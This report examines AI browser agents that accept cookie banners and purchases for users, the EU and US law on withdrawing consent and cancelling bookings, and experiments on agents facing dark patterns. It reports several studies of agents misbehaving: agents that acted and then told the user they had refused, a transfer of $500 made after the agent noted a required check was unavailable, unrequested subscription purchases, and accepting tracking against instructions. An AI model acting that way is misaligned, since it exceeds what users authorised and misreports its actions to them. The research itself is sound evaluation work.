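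Besides the review and the delay, programmers have to build the layer separately for each service, and some services have no drafts or tentative state to build on. The agent can also lose track of what has happened. If it believes it has sent an email but the email is still a draft, it may write a follow-up to a message the recipient hasn't received. If the software tells it that the email is pending, it has to plan for both approval and rejection.

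The layer also has to recognise what the agent is about to do. It can easily turn a call named "send email" into a draft, but a browser agent sends only a click, so the layer must determine from the page whether the button opens a menu or books a room.

An agent can't leave irreversible steps until last when other steps depend on their results. For example, it may have to secure a concert ticket before it knows which night to book a hotel room. Disclosure is even harder to postpone, since a draft protects the user only until someone else reads it. To prevent tracking in the same way, the software would have to refuse consent or block the vendors' scripts before the first page of hotel rooms loads.

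## What the law says about withdrawing consent and cancelling

No software can retrieve the user's travel dates once vendors have received them. The law can still require the vendors to stop using the dates and delete them, and it can require a shop to take back a purchase. Data protection law covers the consent to tracking, while consumer and contract law cover the room booking.

### Withdrawal works forwards

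Under Article 7(3) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, people may withdraw consent at any time, and withdrawing it must be as easy as giving it (EUR-Lex). Withdrawing consent doesn't affect whether earlier processing was lawful.

Suppose the agent clicks "accept all" at 10:00 and the user withdraws consent at 18:00. The vendors must stop using her data under that consent at 18:00. But if the consent was valid, whatever they lawfully did with the data in those eight hours remains lawful, including any profile they built. Unlike undo in a text editor, withdrawal doesn't restore the state before the click.

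The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data protection authorities, explains the ease requirement in its *Guidelines 05/2020 on consent under Regulation 2016/679* (2020). People who can consent with one click must be able to withdraw as easily, through the same interface, free of charge and without then receiving a worse service. A festival that collects marketing consent on its ticket page but takes withdrawals only by telephone during office hours breaks the rule. Kancherla and colleagues report that the Dutch authority only recommends that people can reach the setting for withdrawing consent from within the site, while the German authorities don't accept a setting that people have to look for in a privacy policy.

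Comparing the effort of giving consent with the effort of withdrawing it makes sense when the same person does both. The user in Berlin gave consent without clicking anything, so even a one-click withdrawal is more work for her than accepting was.

### Deleting the data and telling the recipients

Once a person withdraws consent, Article 17 requires the company to erase the data it processed on that basis, unless it has another legal ground for processing the data. The booking site has such a ground for the user's name, dates and email address, because it needs them for the reservation. But according to the EDPB, it can't continue the tracking on a different ground without telling her. It may keep proof that she consented for as long as it strictly needs this for legal claims, so a record of the agent's acceptance can remain after she withdraws.

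The European Commission's *What if somebody withdraws their consent* gives the example of a newsletter whose publisher profiles a subscriber by the articles she opens. When she unsubscribes, the publisher must delete everything it collected for the newsletter, including the profile. In the hotel task, the user may have nothing to withdraw, because a pre-ticked box doesn't produce valid consent. The booking site might instead rely on the ePrivacy Directive, which lets sellers email their customers about similar services if the sellers gave them a clear chance to refuse.

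Under Article 19, a company that erases data must tell each recipient, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. It must also name the recipients if the person asks. The duty to tell recipients arises when the company erases the data rather than when the person withdraws consent. Kancherla and colleagues found no specific requirements from the authorities on telling third parties about withdrawn consent.

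The Court of Justice of the European Union filled part of this gap in Case C-129/21 (2022), which concerned a man who wanted his number removed from Belgian telephone directories. The Court held that if several companies rely on a single consent, the person can withdraw it by contacting any one of them, and an authority can require that company to inform the others. A consent string that serves many vendors looks similar.

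A company has one month to report what it has done about an erasure request, and it can take two more if the request is complex. A user who has already deleted her cookies may have deleted the only identifier the company could use to recognize her. Under Article 11, a company that can show it is unable to identify her does not have to act on the request until she supplies information that lets it do so.

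### Getting out of a contract

If an AI agent accepts tracking while booking a room, withdrawing consent to the tracking does not cancel the booking. For most online purchases, the EU's Consumer Rights Directive gives consumers 14 days to withdraw from the contract without giving a reason. For services, the period starts when the contract is made, and for goods, it starts on delivery.

Hotel bookings are an exception to the 14-day right, because Article 16(l) excludes accommodation for non-residential purposes if the contract sets a specific date or period. The reason given in the directive's preamble is that the hotel sets aside a room it may then be unable to fill. The free cancellation in the hotel task therefore comes from the booking's terms. If the agent had chosen a non-refundable rate, the user could not have relied on the 14-day right to cancel.

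| What an agent might buy | 14-day right of withdrawal |
|---|---|
| Hotel room for fixed dates | No |
| Concert ticket for a fixed date | No |
| Suitcase | Yes, though the buyer may have to pay for the return |
| Film to stream immediately | No, if the buyer agreed to an immediate start and acknowledged losing the right |

With the film, the agent could give up the user's undo window by ticking a box.

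Since 19 June 2026, Directive (EU) 2023/2673 has required traders who sell through a website or app to show a function labelled "withdraw from contract here", or something equally clear, throughout the withdrawal period. The consumer identifies herself and the contract, then presses a second button to confirm. The trader sends an acknowledgement with the date and time. An agent could probably find this standard label more easily than a link in a footer. But the duty applies only where a right of withdrawal exists, so the booking site doesn't have to offer the function for the room.

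The user may also be able to avoid the contract because a consumer isn't bound if the order button didn't show that pressing it creates an obligation to pay. In Case C-249/21 (2022), a customer had reserved hotel rooms on Booking.com with a button marked "complete booking" and then didn't arrive. The Court of Justice ruled that only the words on the button count, and left the German court to decide whether these were clear enough. The rule protects people who may not realise that a click costs money. It is less obvious how a court would apply it to software that had read the whole page.

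### Cancelling in the United States

The United States has no general 14-day right to cancel online purchases. In 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) adopted a "click-to-cancel" rule, which would have required sellers to make cancelling a subscription as easy as signing up. The Court of Appeals for the Eighth Circuit struck it down in July 2025, days before its main provisions were due to apply, because the FTC had skipped a preliminary analysis that the law requires for rules with large economic effects. The court didn't reject the idea of requiring easier cancellation, and in December 2025 the FTC invited comments on a petition for a new rule.

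An older federal law, the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act, still requires sellers to provide a simple way to stop recurring charges. Neither that law nor the failed rule covers a single hotel booking. California law does, and it lets guests cancel a reservation in the state without penalty within 24 hours of booking if they booked at least 72 hours before check-in.

Section 10 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law that nearly every state has adopted, lets an individual avoid a transaction that resulted from her error in dealing with another party's automated system, if the system gave her no chance to prevent or correct the error. She must promptly report the error, return or destroy what she received as instructed, and not have benefited from it.

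Section 10's special rule would help someone who typed 11 nights instead of one on a site that charged her immediately, but it probably wouldn't help the user of an agent. Most checkouts show a summary before payment, which is a chance to correct the error even if only the agent sees it. The section also refers to an error "made by the individual", while the act treats a program that acts without human review as an electronic agent in its own right. Section 14 allows two such programs to form a contract even if no person was aware of what they did. If the special rule doesn't apply, the user has to rely on the ordinary law of mistake.

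### Whether an agent can consent for a user

*When an AI Agent Says 'I Agree,' Who's Consenting?* (Rida, 2025) starts from the law on representatives. An AI agent has no legal personality, so its click expresses a person's will, and it binds her if she gave the agent authority. This argument is strongest when a user has told her agent to accept audience measurement on a particular site and refuse advertising, because the agent is then carrying out a decision she has already made. The EDPB also accepts in principle that people could consent through browser settings, so they don't necessarily have to decide at the banner.

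In *Why AI Shouldn't Decide What We Share with AI*, Vrecar argues that an AI system can't give consent for anyone. Article 4(11) of the GDPR defines consent as a "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous indication of the data subject's wishes". A user who hasn't seen the request doesn't know who wants her data or why, so the agent's click is no indication of her wishes. Vrecar would let AI explain a privacy policy but leave the decision to the user.

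Under both arguments, the agent in the hotel task had no evident authority to accept tracking, because the user asked for a room and expressed no wish about tracking. The two positions differ when a user has given explicit instructions, and the difficulty then is that the user lacks information when giving them. The EDPB would require browser settings to separate the purposes and name the companies, but a user can't know in advance which vendors the next site uses. An instruction for one site and its named companies might pass this test, but "accept whatever gets you to the rooms" would not. Rida's text is an opinion article and Vrecar's is a short position paper, and neither cites a court decision on an agent's cookie click.

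The definition of consent matters only for acceptance. A site that needs consent for tracking may not track without it, so an agent's click on "reject" doesn't have to meet the conditions for valid consent.

### Why an invalid click still has effects

When the agent clicks a consent banner in the user's browser, the banner software writes the same consent string as if the user had clicked. The string doesn't record who clicked, so vendors that read it have no reason to stop processing the user's data.

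Under Article 7(1), the company has to prove that the person consented. The EDPB suggests keeping information about the session and a copy of what the site displayed. These records could show that someone pressed the button after the right text appeared, but not that the user read it. Companies also tend to be asked for this proof only after a complaint or an investigation, when the auctions are long over.

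If an authority or court then finds the consent invalid, the user is better off than if she had withdrawn it. The earlier processing had no lawful basis unless the company can show another, and Article 17 gives her a separate right to have unlawfully processed data erased. She may also claim compensation for damage, but she can use these rights only if she learns of the click.

### When the user has revoked the agent's authority

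A user can also be bound by a purchase she no longer wanted the agent to make. Under apparent authority, a third party may hold her to an agent's act if her own conduct gave the third party good reason to believe the agent was authorised. In American law, apparent authority can continue after the actual authority ends, for as long as the third party's belief remains reasonable. In German law, if the user told a third party about the agent's authority, that third party is protected until she tells it the authority has ended, unless it already knew or should have known.

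Suppose the user has registered the agent with the booking site as her representative. She later tells the agent to make no more bookings, but it books a second hotel anyway. The site still has the registration, and the booking was made with a valid login and a saved card, so the site has a good argument for keeping the payment. To protect herself, she has to tell the site, as well as the agent, that the agent may no longer book for her.

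The case is weaker if the site never knew that an agent was involved. In 2011 Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled that a woman whose husband had used her eBay account without her knowledge wasn't bound merely because she had failed to protect her password. A user who deliberately gives an agent her login has done more than fail to protect it, so a court could decide differently.

Rida suggests that Europe's planned digital identity wallets could carry proof of an agent's authority, such as permission to spend up to €100, and that a shop could check this proof online. This would help a user who had revoked that authority only if the shop checked again before each purchase and the wallet showed the revocation. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) warn in *Law at the Speed of AI* that current agent protocols can show technical authorisation but not whether anyone validly granted the legal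 authority behind it.

### A signal from the browser

If browsers sent each user's tracking preferences to sites and sites had to obey them, an agent would have fewer consent banners to answer. The European Commission proposed such a rule in November 2025 as Article 88b of the GDPR, part of a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. Vrecar also supports a browser standard, and eight of ten people who tried a prototype preferred it to ordinary banners. All ten were men aged 18 to 30, so the result may not hold for other users.

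The Council of the EU, which represents the member states, dropped the article on 18 June 2026, according to Rijo's *19 groups ask EU to re-insert the cookie banner fix* (2026). Dachwitz attributes the decision to intensive lobbying in *Deutschland und Google wollen Cookie-Banner retten* (2026). The 19 groups want the article back, with signals that bind each company for each purpose. In *Press Publishers Slam EU Digital Omnibus Council Deal* (2026), the European Publishers Council objects that the article would give browser makers more control over publishers' relationships with readers.

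The member states adopted their negotiating position on 21 October, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026) confirms that this position leaves out the browser proposal entirely. The European Parliament could still restore the proposal, but Ströbele Romero's *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (2026) reports that the camps there disagreed widely in early October. Negotiations can't begin until Parliament adopts a position, which it had not done by 24 November, according to Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap Data Protection Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026).

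California already requires many businesses to obey a browser signal, but only as an opt-out from the sale or sharing of personal data. From January 2027, browsers in the state must offer a setting that sends this signal.

The Council's text would still require sites to offer refusal in one click and, after a refusal, to wait at least four months before asking again for the same purpose, as Playtech.ro's *UE vrea să elimine o parte dintre mesajele enervante* explains. The Commission had proposed six months, according to Kosmo's *Datenschutz oder Profit*. After an acceptance, the site shouldn't ask again while it can lawfully rely on that consent. So if an agent accepted tracking, the user might never see a banner alerting her to the choice.

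## Experiments on what agents accept

To study which button an agent presses on a consent banner, researchers have mostly used websites they built themselves, where they control the wording and the buttons.

### Six models and nine banners

Saito and colleagues ran 24,120 trials in real browsers, on mock websites that opened with a consent banner blocking the page. Each agent combined Browser Use, open-source software that lets a language model operate a browser, with one of six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. In some trials the instructions didn't mention cookies. In others they required the agent to deny all cookies for the user's privacy, or presented the task as an emergency. Saito and colleagues published the study at CHI 2026, a conference on human-computer interaction, as an extended abstract rather than a full paper.

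In trials where the agent answered the cookie banner, agents with no instruction about cookies accepted 84.5% of the time. Agents instructed to deny cookies still accepted 14.4% of the time. Both rates varied widely with the banner's design.

| Banner design | Accepted, no instruction | Accepted, instruction to deny |
|---|---|---|
| No decline button | 100.0% | 46.7% |
| Pre-checked options | 98.7% | 37.3% |
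| Manipulative language | 98.6% | 12.1% |
| Highlighted accept button | 95.1% | 13.6% |
| Tricolor | 95.0% | 7.5% |
| Control | 92.0% | 5.2% |
| Invisible label | 90.1% | 4.6% |
| Highlighted decline button | 61.8% | 1.0% |
| Consequence banner | 24.6% | 2.8% |

Agents accepted the plain control banner 92% of the time, so manipulative designs could raise the rate only slightly. Designs that favoured privacy had a much bigger effect. Highlighting the decline button cut acceptance by 30 percentage points, and the consequence banner cut it by 67, both without changing the agent's instructions. But a website that profits from tracking has no reason to use either design.

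When nobody mentioned cookies, the banner's design affected acceptance more than the choice of model did. Cramér's V, a measure of association that runs from 0 to 1, was 0.64 for the design and 0.26 for the model. Acceptance ranged from 70.3% with OpenAI's o4-mini to 98.0% with its GPT-4o-mini.

The models differed more when they were instructed to deny. Claude Sonnet 4's acceptance rate fell from 88.1% to 1.8%, but GPT-4o-mini still accepted in 46.7% of trials and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 25.6%. These two models account for most of the overall rate of 14.4%, since the other four average about 4%. The smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted in only 2.7% of trials, so paying for Gemini 2.5 Pro would not have protected the user.

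Even a low acceptance rate adds up over a long task. If an agent answers banners on ten sites and each answer is independent, then at 14.4% per banner the chance that it accepts at least one is 1 − 0.856¹⁰, or about 79%. At Claude Sonnet 4's rate, the chance is about 17%.

### What the 84.5% is a share of

The 84.5% acceptance rate is 5,213 of 6,169 trials, and the 14.4% rate is 917 of 6,351. If the 24,120 trials were split equally among the three kinds of instruction, each kind had 8,040. About 1,900 of the trials without a cookie instruction would then have no explicit answer to the banner. The two acceptance rates would be about 65% and 11% if calculated from all 8,040 trials of each kind.

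The difference matters because an unanswered banner counts as a refusal in Germany but not in California. The lower figures are therefore closer to the Berlin user's risk of ending a task with tracking accepted. In California, counting only acceptances would understate the tracking.

Takuya Kataiwa, one of the study's two lead authors, omits this qualification in a Japanese essay, *AIと共生するためのポストヒューマニズムデザイン* (片岩, 2026), which gives 84.5% as a share of trials without a limit. The essay attributes the high rate to agents seeing a layer over the page that a click will remove, where a person sees a question about privacy.

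### The banner that no agent accepted

*Machine-Readable Ads* only partly supports that explanation. The task was to summarise the headline article on the researchers' copy of the newspaper site. GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash, again in Browser Use, each attempted it ten times with each of three banners. All three banners had an "accept all" button, but refusing required opening a second screen with detailed settings.

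| Banner | GPT-4o | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strip at the foot of the page, which visitors could ignore | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Box that blocked the page until the visitor chose | 8 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Box with crudely manipulative wording | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

GPT-4o accepted only the banner that was in its way, as Kataiwa's explanation predicts. Claude and Gemini also accepted the strip every time, although it blocked nothing. No model opened the detailed settings in any run.

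The last row seems to contradict Saito and colleagues, whose manipulative wording pushed acceptance up to 98.6%. Several differences between the experiments could explain the gap, which is too large to be due to chance, even with only 30 runs.

One difference is the wording of the newspaper banner, which warned that "this offer expires automatically" and claimed that 97.3% of users chose "full activation". That sounds more like a scam or an advertisement than a request for consent, and a model may have learned to avoid such text. Milder pressure would not set off the same reaction. The models also differed, as none of the three is among Saito's six.

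The two studies also counted differently. Saito's percentages cover only trials in which the agent answered the banner, while the newspaper experiment counted every run. The 30 newspaper runs without an acceptance were apparently not refusals, because the "deny all" button was in the settings, which no model opened. The agents may have read the article from the page's code with the banner still in place, or given up. Saito's method would have excluded such runs. A fair comparison would put the same sentences into both layouts and record whether each agent accepted, refused, ignored the banner or abandoned the task.

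These agents agreed to paid subscriptions as well as cookies. When the researchers asked them to enter any competition on the site, and entry required a subscription, GPT-4o and Claude each bought one in all ten runs and Gemini in seven. The prompt supplied card details but didn't mention spending money. The same models never bought a subscription to read an article behind a paywall. They seem to have treated payment as permitted when the goal depended on it, and an agent might accept a non-refundable room for the same reason.

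Sometimes the agent's software grants or refuses a permission without involving the model. The models couldn't operate the browser's own location-permission dialog. In the setup that worked, Browser Use approved location requests in advance, so no dialog appeared, whereas OpenAI's agent Operator rejected them automatically. Browser Use's approval would not appear in a log of the model's clicks, so the user would have to look for it in the software's configuration.

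### What people catch when they watch

An agent can also accept something by leaving it alone, as with the newsletter box in the hotel booking. For *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), Tang, Chen and colleagues built 16 websites with one dark pattern each and tested six agents on them. Four were general language models running in Browser Use, and the other two, Operator and Anthropic's Claude Computer Use, were designed specifically for operating computers.

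Operator and Computer Use stopped and asked the user, but all four Browser Use agents left a harmful default in place. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3 noted in their written reasoning that the box for sharing information was already ticked, and concluded that they didn't need to touch it. This suggests that the two agents saw the box and lacked a reason to change it, though Tang and colleagues acknowledge that written reasoning doesn't always reflect what led to an action.

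In the second part of the study, 22 people each did eight of the tasks alone and watched recordings of Operator doing the other eight. They could let a recording run to approve the agent's actions or skip to reject them. Tang and colleagues write that people were less likely to fall for the dark pattern in 14 of the 16 tasks when they were watching, but their table shows an improvement in only ten, with a tie at 100% in four and a decline in two.

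| Dark pattern | Avoided by people working alone | Avoided by people watching Operator |
|---|---|---|
| Trick questions | 45.5% | 81.8% |
| Bad defaults | 33.3% | 80.0% |
| Forced communication or disclosure | 25.0% | 50.0% |
| Hidden information | 20.0% | 33.3% |
| Forced registration | 40.0% | 25.0% |

In each of the other 11 tasks, more than 90% of the watchers avoided the pattern. The five tasks in the table are the same five where Operator, working without a person in the first part, had protected the user only by stopping to ask. An agent that asks before accepting leaves the outcome to someone who may simply say yes. With hidden information, two out of three watchers in effect said yes. Each percentage is based on about a dozen people, so the exact values could easily shift.

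Watchers did well on the remaining tasks partly because they were cautious and often ended a task as soon as the agent did something unexpected, such as skipping the terms and conditions. For the user in Berlin, ending the task would prevent the unwanted agreement but also leave her without a room.

People also noticed less of the page while watching the agent. Several looked only at the item it had selected and missed the pressure tactics on other products. When asked whether they had noticed a dark pattern, people said no 66% of the time after watching the agent and 59% of the time after working alone. A user could therefore supervise the whole booking and still not know what there is to undo.

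### Why warnings in the prompt fall short

Cuvin, Zhu and Yang (2025), in *DECEPTICON*, tested agents on a much larger collection of dark patterns, with 600 tasks on generated websites and 100 on saved copies of real ones. Every dark pattern is avoidable. On the generated sites, the patterns worked on agents in 59.6% to 78.5% of attempts, depending on the agent, and on people in 31%. When the researchers removed the dark patterns, the agents completed nearly every task and never ended up with the unwanted result.

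The gap between people and agents was smallest for "sneaking" patterns, such as items that a shop adds to the basket or boxes it ticks in advance. These worked on people in 54.5% of attempts, slightly more often than on the most resistant agent. Agents were far more susceptible than people to "social proof", such as a notice that many others are viewing a product. It worked on agents in 60% to 94% of attempts and on people in 18%.

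All six of Tang's agents resisted social proof. But their reasoning rarely mentioned the manipulation, and Tang and colleagues suspect the agents avoided it by accident, for instance by picking the first item at a reasonable price. In one of Cuvin's tasks, the agent has to buy the best air fryer, and a model may treat a product's popularity, or even a pop-up urging people to buy it, as evidence of quality.

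Cuvin and colleagues conclude that more capable models are easier to manipulate. Dark patterns worked on the smallest version of the Qwen-2.5-VL model in 38.5% of attempts and on the largest in 73.7%. But the smallest version also failed at most tasks, and in about half of its attempts it neither reached the goal nor triggered the pattern. Some of the increase may occur because larger models get far enough into the task to encounter the pattern. The relationship also doesn't hold across the commercial models, since the patterns worked less often on GPT-5 than on the older GPT-4o.

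The researchers then added definitions and examples of dark patterns to the prompt, along with an instruction to avoid them. The warning made the patterns only 12% less effective on average. A second model that inspected each page and flagged the suspicious element brought the average reduction to 28.6%.

Warnings helped most against visible pressure, such as countdowns and popularity claims. They helped less against misleading text that looks like an ordinary part of the site, and patterns that take several steps to get around remained difficult even after the second model had identified them. Most of the remaining failures came from faulty reasoning rather than from failing to notice the pattern. In one attempt, an agent with the warning in its prompt remarked that nobody reads terms and conditions and chose a button marked "TLDR: ACCEPT". In another, an agent without a warning recognised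 a double negative as deceptive and worked out that "yes" meant sharing the user's data. It wrote that it didn't want to share the data, but then chose "yes".

Saito's instruction to deny all cookies worked much better than these warnings, though the experiments are too different to compare directly. The instruction specified one outcome on one kind of screen, while an agent given the warning had to recognise a trick and work out how to avoid it. Users would probably do better to tell an agent to "refuse all tracking" than to "watch out for manipulative websites".

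### Acting first and refusing afterwards

These models date mostly from 2024 and 2025, and nobody seems to have published a repeat of Saito's experiment with 2026 models. In *AGENTABSTAIN*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They studied whether an agent recognises when it should refuse or ask instead of acting, which is a broader subject than consent.

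One experiment used 263 pairs of tasks in simulated services such as email, banking and travel booking. The tasks in each pair are the same except for one change that makes it wrong to act, such as a missing detail or two sources that contradict each other. An agent passes a pair only if it acts on the original task and holds back on the changed one, so an agent that always refuses scores zero. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest of the 17 models, with 59.5%, closely followed by Opus 4.7.

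Agents were no more careful when an action would change something. They held back correctly in 58.5% of the tasks that involved such a change and in 61.8% of those that asked only for information. Recent Claude and Gemini models were better than their predecessors at recognising when to stop, but OpenAI's GPT-5 series and DeepSeek got worse at this while getting better at completing tasks. The agents of 2026 therefore may not accept fewer banners than Saito's did.

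In 115 runs, or 2.6% of those in which the agent should have held back, it carried out the action and then told the user that it had refused. On tasks involving a change, GPT-5.1 did this in about one run in ten and GPT-5.2 in 8.6%. Sometimes the agent detected the problem too late. Seven models cancelled a flight before detecting that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. In other runs, the agent identified the problem before acting. For example, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 acknowledged that a required check was unavailable and then transferred $500 anyway.

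A false refusal, in which the agent accepts something but reports declining it, harms the user through the change itself and also gives her less reason to look for that change than if the agent had reported nothing. If the booking agent bought an optional insurance policy but said it had declined it, she would be unlikely to check her bank statement for the charge.

Liu and colleagues count any action that changes the simulated environment as irreversible, including some that would be easy to undo, such as creating a file. Their figures therefore measure agents' failures to refrain from acting, not irreparable harm.

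### Commercial agents and real websites

In *Privacy Practices of Browser Agents*, Ukani, Haddadi and colleagues (2025) examined eight commercial agents, including ChatGPT Agent, Perplexity's Comet and Claude for Chrome. They built a shoe shop whose product links led to other websites, some with consent banners, and asked each agent to find the lowest price. The user had named only the shop, so the agent had no evidence that she trusted the linked sites. This resembles the hotel task, where the user named no site. Google's Project Mariner asked the user how to answer a banner, so accepting without asking is a design decision.

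Withdrawing consent later can also depend on what the agent's software keeps. Help Net Security's *Browser agents don't always respect your privacy choices*, a trade-press account of such tests, describes four agents that saved profile data by default. One of them saved it without telling users and gave them no way to delete it. If the user in Berlin had that agent, the advice to delete her cookies after withdrawing consent would not help her.

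*Beyond the Landing Page* (2026) used Browser Use agents to visit live sites and recorded which domains the browser contacted after each click. On 71 sites, the browser contacted an average of 8.96 new domains in the ten seconds after a consent click, compared with 0.42 after an ordinary click. These averages are approximate because not every new domain belongs to a tracker, and software rather than a person decided which clicks concerned consent. If the user's chance to undo the consent began when they read the agent's report, most of these contacts would already have happened.

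### How close the tests come to reversal

Saito and colleagues remark in their discussion that sites bury the setting for reversing consent, but their experiment did not test this. They never asked an agent to find the setting or withdraw its consent, so neither acceptance rate shows how hard that would have been.

On one of Tang's websites, the shop slipped a duplicate item into the basket. Claude 3.7 Sonnet noticed it and paid for it anyway, although it could have removed the item in a moment without anyone's help. The other three Browser Use agents also failed, whereas 70% of the people working alone corrected the basket. Operator and Computer Use avoided the extra item too. This evidence comes from a single website, but it suggests that an agent may not reverse even an easy, visible mistake unless the correction is part of its goal.

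In the newspaper experiment, the agents had instructions to keep a subscription only if a discount or a longer free trial was available, and otherwise to cancel it. They advised keeping it in 27 of 30 runs. Claude pointed to discounts advertised on the site, so its advice may have followed the instructions, and the result doesn't show whether the agents could have completed a cancellation.

*DECEPTICON* tests obstruction, a category that includes services that are easy to join and hard to leave. Obstruction worked on agents in 86% to 100% of attempts and on people in 44%. The category also covers sites that make prices hard to compare, and Cuvin and colleagues give no separate figure for cancelling. If cancellation tasks are typical of the category, agents are much worse than people at getting out of what they have accepted.

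Testing reversal properly would require a longer experiment. The agent would accept a banner and carry on with its task before the user asked it to withdraw consent. The researchers would then have to check whether the agent found the setting, whether the consent record changed, and whether the vendors stopped receiving data.

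## Experiments and surveys on how people treat reversible choices

Outside experiments, nobody prompts users to withdraw their consent, and few people seem to think of it themselves. Kormylo and Adjerid, in *Reconsidering Privacy Choices*, cite research by Johnson and colleagues (2020) on AdChoices, an American programme that lets people opt out of advertisements based on their browsing. People had opted out for only 0.23% of ad impressions (individual showings of an advertisement). Some scholars take such figures as a sign that people don't mind the tracking, while regulators point to settings buried in complex menus. The figure can't show which explanation is right, because people who don't mind tracking and people who never found the setting both leave tracking on.

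Experiments can separate these explanations better, although most of them measure the first choice and stop there.

### Telling people they can change their minds

Kormylo and Adjerid tested whether people choose differently when they are told they can reverse their choice. Their 1,526 participants created a research profile with details such as gender, location and education. They then answered questions about crime, sex and romance in what looked like three separate studies. Before each study, they could log in, which tied their answers to the profile, or continue as a guest.

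The page preselected logging in (a permissive default) for some participants and the guest option (a protective default) for others. The rest had to choose for themselves. Within each group, some people read that they could change the decision by contacting the survey administrators, some read that it was final, and some read nothing about whether they could change it.

When participants first faced the choice, about 92% logged in under the permissive default, 81% when they had to choose and 51% under the protective default. The default screens showed only the selected option, so a participant with the protective default had to untick "Continue as guest" to log in. Some of the gap may therefore come from hiding the alternative.

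The statements about reversibility made no measurable difference under the permissive default or the active choice. Under the protective default, both statements lowered the share of people who logged in by about the same amount, from 56% with no statement to 47% when people were told the decision was reversible and 46% when they were told it was final.

Kormylo and Adjerid had predicted that the warning would weaken the default. They now suggest that any mention of reversing a decision alerts people to a privacy risk, whether it says the decision can be reversed or can't. This would explain why the two statements had the same effect, but not why people who had to choose for themselves ignored both. They answer that the alert affects people only when the page has also preselected the protective option. They did not test this explanation separately.

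The result is also statistically weak, because it is significant only at the 10% level. If the statements had no effect, a difference this large would turn up in nearly one experiment in ten. The abstract gives the increase in the default's effect as up to 50%, but the regression figures imply about a third. To reverse a choice, participants had to write to the administrators, which takes more effort than clicking an undo button. Kormylo and Adjerid don't report whether anyone did so.

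Earlier experiments make their reading more plausible. *The impact of reversibility on the decision to disclose personal information* (Peer and Acquisti, 2016) describes three studies in which some people learned that they could later revise what they disclosed, others learned that they couldn't, and a control group learned neither. Mentioning either possibility made people disclose more carefully. In shops, by contrast, earlier research found that return policies increase purchases. One possible reason, though only a guess, is that a shopper who returns a coat gets her money back, whereas someone who retracts a confession can't be sure that nobody has read it.

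Being able to reverse a choice can also change how people feel about it afterwards. In *Decisions and Revisions*, Gilbert and Ebert (2002) let photography students choose which of their prints to keep. Students who could still change their minds liked their prints less than those who couldn't, although students had expected this to make no difference. In further studies, Gilbert and Ebert found that the option to change a decision interferes with the mental processes that normally make people content with it, but that most people want the option anyway.

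Neither effect applies easily to the user in Berlin. A sentence such as "you can change this at any time" would appear on the banner, which the agent reads and she doesn't, so it can't make her more careful. None of these experiments tested whether such a sentence makes a language model more careful. She also didn't make a decision that she could grow content with, so the drawback that Gilbert and Ebert found gives designers little reason to deny her a way to undo the agent's choice.

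### What an extra click does

In *Designing Consent*, Farronato, Fradkin and Lin (2025) had 563 Americans install a browser extension that replaced websites' consent banners with its own, or added one where a site had none. Participants visited 20 assigned sites and then browsed as usual for a week. The extension picked one of six banner designs at random for each new site. It passed the participant's answer on to the site where it could, so the choices had consequences.

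The table shows the estimated answers during the week of ordinary browsing. The remaining visitors chose individual cookie categories.

| Banner | Accept all | Reject all | Close without choosing |
|---|---|---|---|
| All options visible | 61% | 14% | 22% |
| "Reject all" behind an extra click | 66% | 5% | 24% |
| "Accept all" behind an extra click | 18% | 23% | 52% |

Hiding an option on a banner deterred at least two thirds of the people who would have picked it. Colour and order mattered much less, and moving "accept all" to the top raised acceptance by under four percentage points. When the banner hid "accept all", most of the people this deterred closed the window without choosing.

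The setting for withdrawing consent is also often at least one extra click away. If one extra click deters most people who would otherwise refuse when asked, it will probably deter at least as many who first have to remember the question. The experiment can't confirm this, because the extension asked about each site only once and recorded no later changes.

Closing a banner also didn't do what most people thought. In the final survey, 52.2% believed that it meant refusing cookies and 21.7% that it meant accepting them, while American sites usually treat it as acceptance. A later passage on how the researchers modelled these beliefs swaps the two shares, but *Designing Consent* (Lin, 2026), a later version of the paper, repeats the 52.2% for people who expected a refusal. If that is right, many people had accepted tracking while believing that they had declined it, and they had as little reason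 as the user in Berlin to look for a withdrawal setting.

Farronato and colleagues also used a model to compare banners on each site with a single choice in the browser, which no participant tried. The model infers people's preferences from their clicks and puts a dollar value on their time. Participants spent an average of 7.3 seconds on a banner that showed all the options, and they visited 53 sites a week. In the model, a browser-level choice is worth $3.70 more per person per week than the best banner design, even if everyone understood what closing the banner did. In the survey, 62.4% preferred a browser-level tool and 13.4% preferred to choose site by site.

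Most of the $3.70 is the value of saved time. A user whose agent answers the banners has already saved that time, so the figure is a poor estimate of what she would gain from a browser setting. Her benefit would be that sites receive her own preference instead of the agent's guess.

### Setting the controls correctly

Even a user who finds the right settings page may not get the result she wants. The Behavioural Insights Team's *Active Online Choices* describes three British trials, each with about 2,000 people, for the government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation. Participants picked one of three descriptions of a fictional person, Alex, who was relaxed, partly concerned or very concerned about privacy, and then adjusted mock settings to match Alex's wishes. Each choice therefore had a right answer, which it couldn't have had if participants were choosing for themselves.

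With a design based on existing browser settings, participants got about 36% of the choices right. Two simpler designs raised this to just over 70%. On a mock smartphone, new designs raised accuracy from about 65% by 13 to 21 percentage points. On a mock social network, none of the new designs helped, and participants got just over 70% right with each.

Differences in defaults, as well as simplicity, may have contributed to the gains. The existing designs had options already selected, while the new browser and smartphone designs made people choose. The trials also took everyone directly to the right page and switched off irrelevant settings, so real users would probably do worse with the existing designs than the participants did.

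One of the browser designs offered a week-long trial, after which people could reconsider. A trial suits choices whose effects take time to show, but participants answered questions immediately after adjusting the settings, without going through the trial week.

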